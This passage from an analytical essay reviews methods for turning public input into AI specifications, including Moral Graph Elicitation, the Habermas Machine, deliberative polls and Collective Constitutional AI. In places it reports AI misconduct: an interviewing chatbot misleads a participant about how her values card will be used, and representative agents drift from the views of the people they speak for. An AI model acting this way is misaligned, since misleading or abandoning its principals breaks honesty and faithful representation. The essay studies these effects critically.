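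The researchers found only one small cycle, a loop in which each value is judged wiser than the one before it and the first is judged wiser than the last. They ignored its edges when they ranked the values. In its first count, the institute found 71 possible edges with enough votes to consider, and it dropped only two because people disagreed about the direction. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that most conflicts of value are illusory. They expect real struggles for power to appear as cycles, and suggest voting or separate personalised models for those cases.

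But a language model chose which of the 3,570 possible pairs of the 85 cards to compare, and it picked pairs in which one card could plausibly be a wiser version of the other. The most directly opposed values may never have appeared in the same story, in which case their conflict could not have produced a cycle or a disputed edge.

Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two comparison studies with 300 Americans each on Polis, a website where participants submit comments and vote on one another's. One repeated the question from *Collective Constitutional AI* about rules for a chatbot, and the other asked about abortion. Interview participants gave more favourable answers than Polis participants on every legitimacy question the researchers compared. This is good evidence that people liked the interviews, but it doesn't establish that the graph is a better objective, since talking with an attentive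 chatbot is likely to be more satisfying than voting on strangers' comments. The institute acknowledged that no participant had used a model trained on the graph, and that satisfaction would probably fall once the graph had real consequences.

### When the slogan is the commitment

*Full-Stack Alignment*, by Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), which all three creators of the method co-wrote, explains most fully why the researchers look behind slogans. It criticises "values-as-text", the practice of recording values as ordinary sentences without a theory of what a value is. People who contribute a phrase such as "Family Values" or "Abolish the Police" may be showing which political tribe they belong to or summarising a detailed view about child welfare or public safety. Software can't tell which from the phrase alone. Whoever controls how the public understands the slogan could then influence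 the AI.

They also share the objection that a constitution's principles are vague. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a model told to be helpful could supply them, refuse, or explain only the concepts. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which restrict what form a value can take without deciding which values are correct. The moral graph is one of their examples.

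This is a good argument for asking people what they mean, but it doesn't justify discarding what they said. A slogan can both signal group membership and express a sincere commitment, as a creed does for many churchgoers. Interviews can also distort what people believe. Edelman and colleagues warn that, after a long conversation with an AI, it is hard to separate what a user would have said unprompted from what she merely accepted from the model's suggestions. Their warning is about values-as-text, but it applies equally to a chatbot that drafts someone's values card.

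A transcript that Klingefjord and colleagues published illustrates the problem. One participant wrote that the girl should not have an abortion, because life is sacred to God and it would be murder. When the chatbot asked about her own life, she recalled thinking she was pregnant in college, when she would have had an abortion. She said she had since matured in her faith and changed her mind. The chatbot wrote her a card called "Religious Adherence", which says that the assistant should help users adhere to their religious beliefs.

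She accepted the card for Christians only, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate hers. The chatbot replied that the card concerned how ChatGPT would interact with her specifically. This was misleading, because the institute's goal was a single model for everyone. She repeated that she agreed "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her and ended the interview. The card mentions neither her restriction to Christians nor the sanctity of life.

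Her card ended up in a part of the graph where the winning value was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasises the user's own relationship with her faith and her personal conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues count this as a success because the result is less ideological. A participant who believes that God forbids abortion could reasonably say that the process had removed her main point. The card's format makes this likely, because it lists things to pay attention to while choosing and has no obvious place for an act that one must never do.

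The researchers' main reply is that participants who began with ideological statements were just as likely as others to say that their values expressed what they cared about. This is evidence against the suspicion that such people felt manipulated. However, a card can express something a person cares about and still omit the commitment she would least like to give up. The researchers' prompt for identifying ideological answers also covered "strong normative judgments about the lives of others", which would include almost any sincere moral objection to abortion.

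The institute concedes in a footnote to its first report that some rules have no underlying value, and says that the chatbot then tends to find something else that matters to the person. The resulting card replaces the commitment without explaining it. A developer could keep the original statement next to the card and ask the participant whether the card may replace it. If she says no, the developer learns that her position is itself the commitment.

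### Whether "wiser" is neutral

The researchers define becoming wiser as moving beyond a value one used to need. Many religious and traditional moralities would describe some of these changes as losing one's way. If a person stops obeying a commandment because she has discovered the deeper purpose behind it, the researchers' definition would count this as growth, while those moralities would see it as an excuse. The stories resemble accounts of personal growth in therapy, in which the narrator followed a rule, felt unhappy and then realised what really mattered.

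The results are consistent with this bias, though they don't prove it. Participants preferred curiosity to discipline, and values about conscience and growth did well on the abortion question. The study treated women who said they had considered an abortion as having relevant expertise. The value they expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more people voted, although it fell slightly in a simple vote count. Klingefjord and colleagues interpret the rise as expertise gaining influence. Opponents of abortion might agree that these women understand the decision better than others, but deny that this makes them experts on what anyone owes a fetus.

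Klingefjord and colleagues would answer that their definition leaves the content open, since participants can vote against any story. They accept that GPT-4 may introduce its own bias and that nobody knows how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest using real stories from participants' conversations instead. Another remedy would be to write equally persuasive stories in both directions and show each participant one at random. In the reverse of the astronomy story, the narrator would chase one interest after another, finish nothing and then discover the value of discipline. If participants approved of whichever story they saw, their votes would reflect the writing more than their values.

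Moral Graph Elicitation might persuade participants to change their values. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot tried to make strict participants' moral judgements more lenient and lenient participants' judgements stricter. Only 53 people took part, and the chatbot had instructions to persuade, unlike the interviewer in Moral Graph Elicitation. But GPT-4 wrote the stories about wisdom used in Moral Graph Elicitation to make each change of values look like an improvement. The institute also reports that 71% of participants said the process clarified their thinking, but a survey cannot easily distinguish discovering one's values from acquiring new ones.

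### What researchers have built since

There has been little direct follow-up in the more than two years since the trial. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B* (2024) is a small open model that marks which value inspired each part of its answer, but the institute trained it on synthetic conversations, not on the values of the 500 Americans. Klingefjord's grant proposal for such a model, *Wise AI*, also promised an academic paper, but the model's documentation says there isn't one. *Full-Stack Alignment* recounts the original study, describes thick models of value as "still mostly theoretical" and leaves open whether the method can work with larger and more diverse populations.

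Other researchers have developed tests that would suit values cards. In *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025), participants played a role-playing game about privacy, and a language model inferred their values from it. A few days later they answered ten yes-or-no questions, and the researchers checked how well the model had predicted the answers. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants rated answers based on their own chat history alongside answers from a persona with opposite values and a random one, without knowing which was which. Either test would be stricter than asking people whether they feel represented, because people may approve of any flattering description.

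OpenAI researchers have tried to find the values behind preferences without interviews. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four answers to a contested question, rate criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, and add criteria of their own. They then used the criteria to score new answers. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, versus the 50% expected from guessing.

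Unlike values cards, these criteria can include outright prohibitions, and the full dataset keeps criteria that conflict with each other. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria for each question, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context and others wanted no religious commentary. The shorter version includes neither request, but it does include an instruction to mention gender equality.

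## Deliberation between opposed groups

Surveys and interviews mostly record what people think before they have heard from anyone who disagrees with them. In a deliberation, people hear the other side's reasons, can change their minds, and sometimes write a text together. A developer could learn from this which conflicts remain once each side understands the other. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) notes, however, that citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected members of the public discuss policy, have brought opinions together in some cases and driven them apart in others.

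### A deliberative poll on chatbots

A deliberative poll measures what members of the public think after they have had time and information to consider an issue. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which the political scientist James Fishkin directs, runs these polls in roughly the following steps:

1. Organisers recruit a sample that resembles the population, and often a control group that will not deliberate.
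2. Participants answer a survey.
3. They read briefing materials that outside experts have checked for balance and accuracy.
4. They discuss the proposals in small groups.
5. They put questions to a panel of experts with different views.
6. They answer the same survey again, and the organisers compare the two sets of answers.

In October 2023 the lab ran such a poll on AI chatbots with Meta. According to MediaPost, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part, and about 1,108 others were in a control group. NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI* reports that the share of the 393 American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% beforehand to 54.4% afterwards, a difference of about 18 people. Agreement that chatbots will make people feel less lonely rose from 31.3% to 38.9% in Germany and by 10.6 percentage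 points in Spain, but hardly changed in Brazil.

The poll also compared people who had used chatbots with people who had not. Non-users were much less willing to let chatbots be offensive, for example. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reports that such gaps generally narrowed because both groups moved towards each other. This is encouraging, but some of the original gap may have come from unfamiliarity with chatbots, which a weekend of information can reduce, whereas few people oppose abortion because they are unfamiliar with the subject.

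The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) compared three forums that Meta held between 2023 and 2025 and found that participants tended to see more benefits from generative AI after deliberating than before. They may simply have learned more about the technology. But Meta sells AI products and helped to organise the forums, so it is reasonable to ask whether different briefing materials would have moved people the other way. In a deliberative poll about abortion, the two sides would probably dispute the briefing materials before deliberation began.

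The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports on a November 2025 poll about AI agents with 503 people in the United States and India. Participants were cautious about letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but became open to it if the agent had safeguards, such as having to get the user's approval before completing an action. A developer can write that condition into a specification. It helps with worries about risks to the user, but not with moral objections to the task itself. For example, an opponent of abortion would still object to an agent booking one, even if the user had to confirm the booking.

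### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

Participants in a deliberative poll answer questions privately at the end, so they never have to agree on a text. Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built an AI system to help groups agree on one. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, by their summary, proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. The system works like a mediator who meets each party privately and then proposes wording to all of them.

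In the experiments, groups of about five people spent roughly 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person first wrote a private opinion, averaging 65 words. A language model then drafted many candidate statements for the group. A second model, the personalised reward model, used each member's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system combined these predicted rankings using a voting rule that prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, then showed the group the top drafts.

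The participants ranked these drafts themselves and wrote private criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to produce revised statements in the same way. Participants ranked the revisions too, then chose between the winning draft and the winning revision.

The personalised model, unlike an ordinary reward model, keeps each member's predicted preferences separate until the vote, so one person's strong feelings can't outweigh the rest. It does not protect a minority, because a draft that three of the five members rank first can win however much the other two dislike it. The minority's main chance to change the text is therefore when members write criticisms.

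### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, 439 people in 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those written by a member of their group. The researchers had trained this member as a mediator and offered them a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, and this comparison did not include a round of criticism. The machine's statements were also about 20 words longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

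A separate group of 155 people rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative than those written by trained amateurs. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. A developer who wants a faithful statement of each side's position therefore has little reason to prefer the machine, except that it takes seconds and can work with many more groups.

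The criticisms improved the statements. Participants chose the revised version over the original in 64% to 68% of cases. They might have liked it only because they had put effort into it, so the researchers also produced some revisions without using the criticisms. Groups still preferred the revisions that used the criticisms.

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's. A group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60 points, and an evenly split group scores zero. Scores rose by about eight points on average after deliberation. A five-person group that moves from a three-to-two split to four-to-one gains 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person changing sides in every five such groups.

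This effect is modest. Another 372 participants rated one another's opinions without seeing a group statement, and their agreement did not change, so reading other people's opinions did not produce the effect. In an exploratory analysis, human mediators brought groups closer together by a similar amount when the mediators' statements beat the machine's, so the private mediation may matter more than the AI.

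The results for minorities are harder to interpret, because minority views gained influence over the group statement even though people more often moved towards the majority. Members disagreed at the start of about 77% of the discussions, and the minority made up 29% of the group on average. The researchers used software to place each text on a line between the two positions, then estimated how much each side had contributed to the group statement. Minorities had a weight of 29% in the original statements, in proportion to their size, and 36% in the revisions. The majority gained members in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the minority in 20% to 26%.

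Tessler and colleagues found no sign that people changed their positions because they had seen more statements favouring the majority. But their measure of influence is approximate, and it is better at detecting which side a text favours than which reasons it contains. A statement on abortion could give opponents of abortion more weight than their share of the group and still omit their belief that a fetus is a human being.

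The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people. The Sortition Foundation, which recruits members for such assemblies, had selected them to resemble the UK population. All the groups discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions in 2023. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of the questions.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
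| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence for the last three shifts is weaker, and this analysis was also exploratory. Support for encouraging national pride also rose, so opinion did not simply move to the left. Opinion on Brexit did not move at all, and Tessler and colleagues say one would expect people to be more entrenched on that issue. Brexit is probably a better guide than the minimum wage to what would happen with abortion, because many British people had come to see their position on Brexit as part of who they were.

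The machine used fine-tuned versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, and current models would probably write better statements. Later researchers have mostly built other systems instead of repeating the experiment with more strongly opposed groups. One example is a platform that Washington, DC, began using in July 2025, on which a chatbot questions each user in a Socratic dialogue (The Stanford Daily, *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC*, 2025).

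### Agreeing on a statement without agreeing on values

Suppose five people discuss whether an AI agent should help a user book an abortion. Three think it should, and two think it should refuse. The machine might write that the agent should give accurate medical information, treat the user with compassion and recognise that people hold deeply different views. All five could honestly agree with that statement without changing their minds about whether the agent should help with the booking.

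Tessler and colleagues accept that participants may support a statement because they think a fair process produced it, even if it doesn't fully match their own view. They call this "settled disagreement". A later paper about the machine, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), defines common ground as what participants accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe it. A high rating can therefore mean that a participant endorses the statement, accepts it as fair, or is just relieved that it is polite.

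The participants' own reports support this reading. In 60.3% of discussions, they said their view had not changed, yet in 66.6% they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did. So in at least a quarter of cases, people kept their view and still preferred the group's wording. Some of those statements may have put people's views better than they could themselves, and others may have been broad enough to fit several views.

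Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, found that broad wording can easily produce agreement. They created AI agents to represent simulated people and had them write policies to govern large groups of AI agents. In all 1,000 deliberations, the agents finished at the earliest possible round because they already agreed. When the researchers instead asked agents to divide a fixed budget among four priorities, the outcomes varied more and there was more potential for dissatisfaction.

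Simulated people may be easier to satisfy than real ones, but the method would be useful with either. After a group approves a statement, a developer can check whether members still disagree about cases where the assistant must do one thing or the other, such as the booking. For people with protected values, the developer should use such a case rather than a budget, because a budget could be another taboo trade-off.

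Deliberation can also help people who never agree. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in which an AI assistant suggested ways to rephrase messages during divisive political conversations. When one person had the assistant, the other reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let political opponents express and advocate their views. Neither changed their position on the policy. This willingness may do more than a small shift of opinion to help people accept a specification as fair.

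### The idea of deliberation built into the machine

*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) argues that the Habermas Machine depends on a narrow idea of what deliberation is for. Its designers treat agreement as the goal, and participants write and rate opinions without speaking to one another. A language model, not the participants, proposed the questions, and the researchers removed those that seemed likely to provoke extremist or offensive comments. Removing them was a sensible way to protect participants, but it probably excluded some of the disputes that matter most to people with opposed worldviews.

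Other critics doubt that the Habermas Machine deserves its name. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reach their own conclusions. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues concede that private mediation deprives participants of nonverbal cues and the chance to get to know one another.

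Privacy also has advantages for a divided group. People can state an unpopular belief without facing those who find it offensive, and a confident speaker cannot talk over them. The criticism of agreement as a goal is stronger. A developer needs a text, but the text could record that a group agrees about medical information and disagrees about bookings. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests that mediators could write such statements. But the Habermas Machine's training rewarded approval, so its drafts would describe a disagreement clearly only where participants preferred that.

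### What groups say in separate sessions

One alternative is to let each group talk among its own members first. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held discussions with 44 people from four groups in the United States: women, Latino Americans, African Americans and Southeast Asian Americans. Each group had two 90-minute online sessions, with different participants in each.

Participants read sample conversations with a chatbot, rated how appropriate the replies were and explained their ratings. They then discussed the samples with a moderator and rated them again anonymously. The researchers had asked experts on hateful speech for relevant themes and picked ambiguous samples, because an obviously insulting reply would teach them little. In one sample, the chatbot told a user from rural Southeast Asia that five years in the software industry meant he was no longer underprivileged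 and could not get a scholarship. A participant objected that the answer might discourage someone from applying to university at all.

Bergman and colleagues turned the participants' comments into 38 rules. Every group wanted factual accuracy and citations, but some rules came from only one group. Latino participants wanted the chatbot to avoid the term "illegal aliens" for undocumented immigrants, and African American participants did not want it to infer a person's race from skin colour. The participants also asked for impartiality far more than developers had. About 21% of the rules' classifications concerned impartiality, compared with 4% for DeepMind's rules for its Sparrow chatbot and none for the Llama 2 rules or Anthropic's 2023 rules for Claude.

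In a mixed session, Latino participants might have had to defend their rule against people who want stricter immigration control and consider "illegal alien" an accurate legal term. Some would probably have kept quiet. This is plausible because Anthis and colleagues cite research showing that status and gender often affect how long people speak in groups. A mediator looking for common ground might also have replaced the rule with "use respectful language", which both sides could accept and interpret in their own way. STELA cannot confirm either effect, because Bergman and colleagues held no mixed sessions. Researchers could test for both by randomly assigning members of each group to mixed or separate discussions and comparing the rules.

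Separate sessions work well for writing a faithful statement of each side's view, but they postpone the conflict between sides. For example, a specification might have to be impartial and also avoid the term "illegal aliens", but supporters of stricter immigration control may regard the approved alternative as partisan. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge such tensions but did not ask participants to resolve them. Participants also did not write the rules. Outside experts checked that the wording reflected participants' comments, but a statement is faithful only if the group's own members recognise it as their view.

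People in the same demographic group can also hold opposed worldviews. Women disagree about abortion, for example, so a session for women could suppress a minority view just as a mixed session could. A developer who wants to understand the abortion dispute should hold separate sessions for people who oppose abortion and people who support access to it, then bring them together to discuss the results.

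### AI agents that deliberate for people

All these methods take time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that even with an AI mediator, participants must keep reading, writing and returning as a discussion develops. It describes a system where AI representatives do this work for them. Anthis and colleagues tested the same idea with 746 Americans, recruited online to match the population on age, gender, race and political affiliation.

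Each participant tried three methods for dividing a budget for AI safety. On privacy, for example, the money could go towards consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data or personal ownership of data. In direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents that imitated other people. With a representative, an agent interviewed the participant and then debated in her place. In the simplest method, a single AI model interviewed her and wrote the budget without debate.

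Participants gave direct discussion an average satisfaction rating of 7.6 out of 10, the representative 6.9 and the single model 6.1. They considered the representative about as fair as direct discussion, with no significant difference. Anthis and colleagues calculate that representatives closed 68% of the gap between the single model and direct discussion in satisfaction, and 82% in fairness. The 68% comes from a questionnaire that participants completed after each process. When participants compared all three directly, representatives closed only a little over half of the satisfaction gap.

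These results show that people can feel fairly treated when an agent speaks for them. No participant debated another person, however, so the results do not show that opponents would accept each other's agents. Some participants also disliked how their agents behaved, and one felt that hers had been "steamrolled".

In a separate experiment, Anthis and colleagues examined which agents got their way. They ran 5,947 deliberations with simulated people and varied the instructions to each agent. They measured influence by comparing the budget a person wanted with the one the group adopted. If *p* is the percentage a person wanted for a priority and *g* is what the group gave it, then

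similarity = 100 − ½(|*p*₁ − *g*₁| + |*p*₂ − *g*₂| + |*p*₃ − *g*₃| + |*p*₄ − *g*₄|)

Suppose someone wants to divide the money 40/30/20/10 and the group divides it equally. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

Simulated people got a budget closer to their wishes when they told their agents to write more or cooperate less. Stating exact figures and speaking later in each round also helped. Telling an agent to argue more analytically had no significant effect. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those based on Mistral Large had the least.

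This is a serious problem for opposed groups because each side would have a reason to make its agent stubborn, and a group that values humility or restraint could lose influence by instructing its agent to act that way. Developers could not detect the problem from satisfaction ratings, because participants with less cooperative agents were more likely to prefer being represented to speaking for themselves. Developers could limit message length and vary the speaking order, but an agent's refusal to compromise is harder to regulate, because some people hold an absolute commitment and others would only pretend to.

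Agents may also stop defending the views of the people they represent. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the underlying model's own leanings during a debate. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used a similar set-up, with three agents on each side of a question and a private survey after every round. In one set of debates, 47% of the agents, which were based on GPT-6-sol, had changed sides by the third round. Unlike someone who is persuaded during a discussion, a person whose agent changes sides has heard none of the arguments and still holds her original view.

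### Whether committed partisans join and stay

Evidence that deliberation works comes from people who agreed to take part. Tessler and colleagues recruited most participants through an online platform that pays them, and state that the method needs people prepared to contribute in good faith. The citizens' assembly matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. It did not select people by political outlook, so it could have included few people with absolute commitments.

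Anthis and colleagues cite research showing that more people are willing to deliberate than scholars had assumed, and that dissatisfaction with ordinary politics attracts people to deliberation. In their own study, more conservative participants were more satisfied with all three processes. These findings give some reason for optimism, but someone who will spend an hour deliberating over a budget for AI safety may still refuse to negotiate over abortion.

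People leaving can also distort the results. If a group is split three to two and one member of the minority walks out, the agreement score rises from 20 points to 50 although nobody has changed their mind. Tessler and colleagues avoided this error in their charts of group agreement by including only discussions in which all five members were present before and after. The charts therefore cannot show whether the people who left were more strongly committed than those who stayed.

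Before inviting people to deliberate on a contested part of a specification, a developer could ask whether they consider their position open to compromise, as Ginges and colleagues asked settlers. It could then report how many absolutists on each side accepted the invitation and how many stayed to the end. Some will decline because they object to the procedure. Others may join but leave over a particular draft, and the developer should ask them which sentence they could not accept.

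## From public input to a written specification

Surveys, interviews and deliberations can give a developer hundreds of statements about how an AI should behave. Before a model can learn from them, someone has to choose which to keep, merge those that overlap and settle the wording. Each of these steps can remove a group's commitment or change its meaning.

### How Polis groups people by their votes

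*Collective Constitutional AI* reports an experiment that used public proposals to train a model. Anthropic ran it in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. Huang and colleagues recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population on age, gender, income and region. They accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this requirement had attracted a lot of spam. They did not balance the sample by politics or religion.

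The participants voted on Polis, where they could agree, disagree or pass on each statement. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements to show what a usable rule looked like, and participants could add their own after voting on at least 30. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person.

Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful comments and irrelevant proposals, which left 275 statements. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because a chatbot couldn't report anyone. An AI agent with access to email could report people, so a developer repeating the exercise today would need to put that proposal to a vote.

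Polis next looks for groups of people who vote alike. It reduces everyone's votes to a position on a two-dimensional map, using a statistical method called principal components analysis, so that people with similar votes end up close together. A clustering algorithm then divides the map into groups. In this case it found two, one about twice as large as the other. (The published sizes, 708 and 386, add up to more than the number of participants, so the proportion is approximate.)

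These groups reflect opinions about chatbots, which may have little to do with worldview. Two people who disagree about abortion could belong to the same group if both want a chatbot to be polite and truthful. Huang and colleagues didn't check how the groups related to people's backgrounds, partly to protect privacy. A developer who wants agreement between opponents and supporters of abortion access would have to ask people about abortion first and define the groups by their answers.

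### Scoring agreement across groups

Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, a score that the creators of Polis had proposed. Researchers call this kind of method bridging, because it favours statements that appeal to groups that usually vote differently. For two groups, A and B, the score of a statement *s* is

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | A, *s*) × P(agree | B, *s*)

where each P is the estimated probability that a randomly chosen member of the group agrees with the statement. The score runs from 0 to 1, and with more groups there are more terms to multiply. The researchers included statements that scored about 0.723 or more. The table applies this rule to four invented statements, assuming that group A is twice as large as group B.

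| Agree in group A | Agree in group B | Agree overall | Group-aware consensus | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 93% | 0.86 | Yes |
| 90% | 80% | 87% | 0.72 | No |
| 100% | 74% | 91% | 0.74 | Yes |
| 95% | 20% | 70% | 0.19 | No |

The last row shows the advantage over a simple majority vote. Seven in ten people support the statement, but most of group B doesn't, and multiplying by 0.20 keeps the score at or below 0.20 however many people in group A support it. Under this rule, a statement can enter the constitution only if at least 72.3% of each group supports it.

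The researchers chose the cut-off to make the public constitution about as long as Anthropic's existing one, which contained 95 distinct ideas, so that their training method would work as usual. They went down the ranking until they had 95 ideas, and the last one scored 0.723. That cut-off has no moral significance, and the statement with 90% and 80% support would probably have been included if Anthropic's document had been longer.

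The cut-off is also more precise than the data. If the votes were spread evenly, each of the 275 statements received at most about 139 votes, about 46 of them from the smaller group. When 80% of 46 people agree, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. With that uncertainty alone, the true score of the statement in the second row could be between roughly 0.61 and 0.83.

The more groups there are, the more support a statement needs in each. With two equally supportive groups, it needs about 85% support in each to pass, and with five it would need about 94%. A developer who divides the public into more groups, perhaps to protect small minorities, therefore has to lower the cut-off or accept a much shorter constitution.

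Small minorities need some protection because the score doesn't measure how strongly people disagree. In the third row, 26% of group B don't agree with the statement. It passes whether they find it slightly annoying or think it requires the AI to take part in a grave wrong. Group-aware consensus prevents one large group from overruling another, but it doesn't detect protected values, and the people who hold them may be too few to form their own group.

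### What the filter leaves out

Participants agreed about most of the statements. The average group-aware consensus was 0.64 and the median was 0.70. Huang and colleagues also calculated a polarisation index, which is 1 minus the gap between the share who agree and the share who disagree, so it ranges from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split. The median was 0.25, which is what a statement would score if 80% agreed, 5% disagreed and 15% passed.

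Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation could overcome partisan divides. This goes further than their evidence, since they didn't compare the votes of people with different politics. Many of the statements were also hard to oppose. Under the final constitution, answers should be friendly, creative, truthful and easy to understand, and people can agree on these qualities while disagreeing about abortion, immigration and gun control. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may accept a principle and still dispute how to implement it. They suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour or asking them to judge particular cases.

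The paper gives two examples of statements that failed because the groups disagreed. One would have the AI put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and the other would have it put personal responsibility and individual liberty before collective welfare. The researchers had written both for the initial list and marked them as potentially controversial. The process worked as they intended here, identifying a real ideological dispute without favouring either side.

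But the model must still respond when a user raises a dispute that the constitution leaves out. Suppose some participants had proposed that the AI should help users find an abortion clinic, and others that it never should. Both statements would probably have failed. A user could still ask for a clinic's address, and the constitution would contain no principle that either side had recognised as being about abortion.

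Huang and colleagues considered an alternative: keeping every statement and using the higher-scoring ones more often in training. A statement that scored 0.19 would count about a quarter as much as one that scored 0.72. This would preserve contested commitments in the document, but the model would sometimes learn from a principle and sometimes from its opposite. Neither side would probably consider the result faithful to its view.

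### Turning statements into training instructions

The researchers merged similar statements so that an idea wouldn't gain weight just because many people had phrased it differently. Three of them did this independently and then resolved their differences. One merged principle favours answers that encourage acceptance of people of different races, religions and sexual orientations, among other things. Some conservative religious participants may have taken "acceptance" to mean treating people kindly, while others took it to mean approving of how they live, in which case the two groups agreed on the word but not its meaning. Participants probably never voted on that exact sentence, since it combined three earlier statements.

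Next, the researchers rewrote each statement as an instruction to choose between two answers, which is the form constitutional AI uses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." This rewording changes a prohibition more than it changes a quality such as respect, which comes in degrees. For example, the statement that AI should never control, rule or lead humans became an instruction to choose the response "least likely" to do so.

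The difference would matter to someone with a protected value. Suppose a rule against helping anyone arrange an abortion had passed the vote. In this format, the model would have to choose the answer that helps least. If one answer gave a clinic's address and the other added the phone number, the model would choose the first, and training would reward an answer that breaks the rule. Two of the public principles, on self-harm and unlawful acts, avoid part of this problem because they also forbid choosing certain responses.

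The researchers did not rank the 75 principles in the finished constitution. In constitutional AI, the model usually judges a pair of answers by a single principle picked at random, so the outcome of conflicts between principles depends on how often each one is picked and how the model interprets it. At least four of the public principles are about avoiding harm or injury, while only one mentions human autonomy by name. Training may therefore have given avoiding harm more weight than autonomy, although nobody voted for that priority.

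In the abortion case, the principle about autonomy favours giving the user the address. The principle against harming "the user or anyone else" could favour either answer, depending on whether the model counts a fetus as "anyone else". The principle about being law-abiding could also favour either answer, depending on where she lives. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model and that future work will need much more human input on them.

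The public supplied most of the ideas, and the researchers made the final decisions about the cut-off, the merging and the wording. They tried to change as little as possible and published their data so that others could check their decisions, but they didn't ask the participants to approve the finished constitution. Participants cast only about 38 votes each, so most of them had never seen most of the 275 statements the researchers chose from.

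### How the publicly trained model behaved

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The "Public" model used the 75 principles, and the "Standard" model used the 58 that Anthropic had written for Claude. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public principles put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people, and described behaviour to encourage more often than behaviour to avoid.

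The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. On BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer it, the Public model was less biased in all nine social dimensions covered. The improvement was particularly large for disability, which fits the emphasis of the public principles. This is the clearest sign that the public's contribution affected the model's behaviour.

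Paid raters who had not taken part in the Polis vote then chatted with both models and found them about equally helpful. They may have seen a small difference in harmlessness, where scores of 0 and 22 imply that they preferred one model about 53% of the time. The paper labels this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it isn't clear which model did better.

The researchers also compared the models' opinions with those of Americans ranging from very conservative to very liberal. The Public model was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every group than the Standard model, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion on political questions. Survey respondents rarely decline, so refusals make a model score as less similar to every group. The lower score does not necessarily mean the public's constitution failed, since people on both sides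 of a dispute may prefer an assistant that withholds its opinion to one that accurately reproduces the average view of their opponents.

The Public model gave more direct answers to questions that evidence can settle. When asked whether the Moon landing was fake, it answered no and explained why, while the Standard model replied that it had no view on controversial claims. The Public model also gave definite moral answers where few people disagree, for instance that dogfighting should be illegal. So the public constitution seems to have made the model more likely to state facts and shared moral judgements, and less likely to take political positions. However, Huang and colleagues chose prompts they expected to show differences between the models, and they had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles.

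### Constitutions drafted from people's reasons

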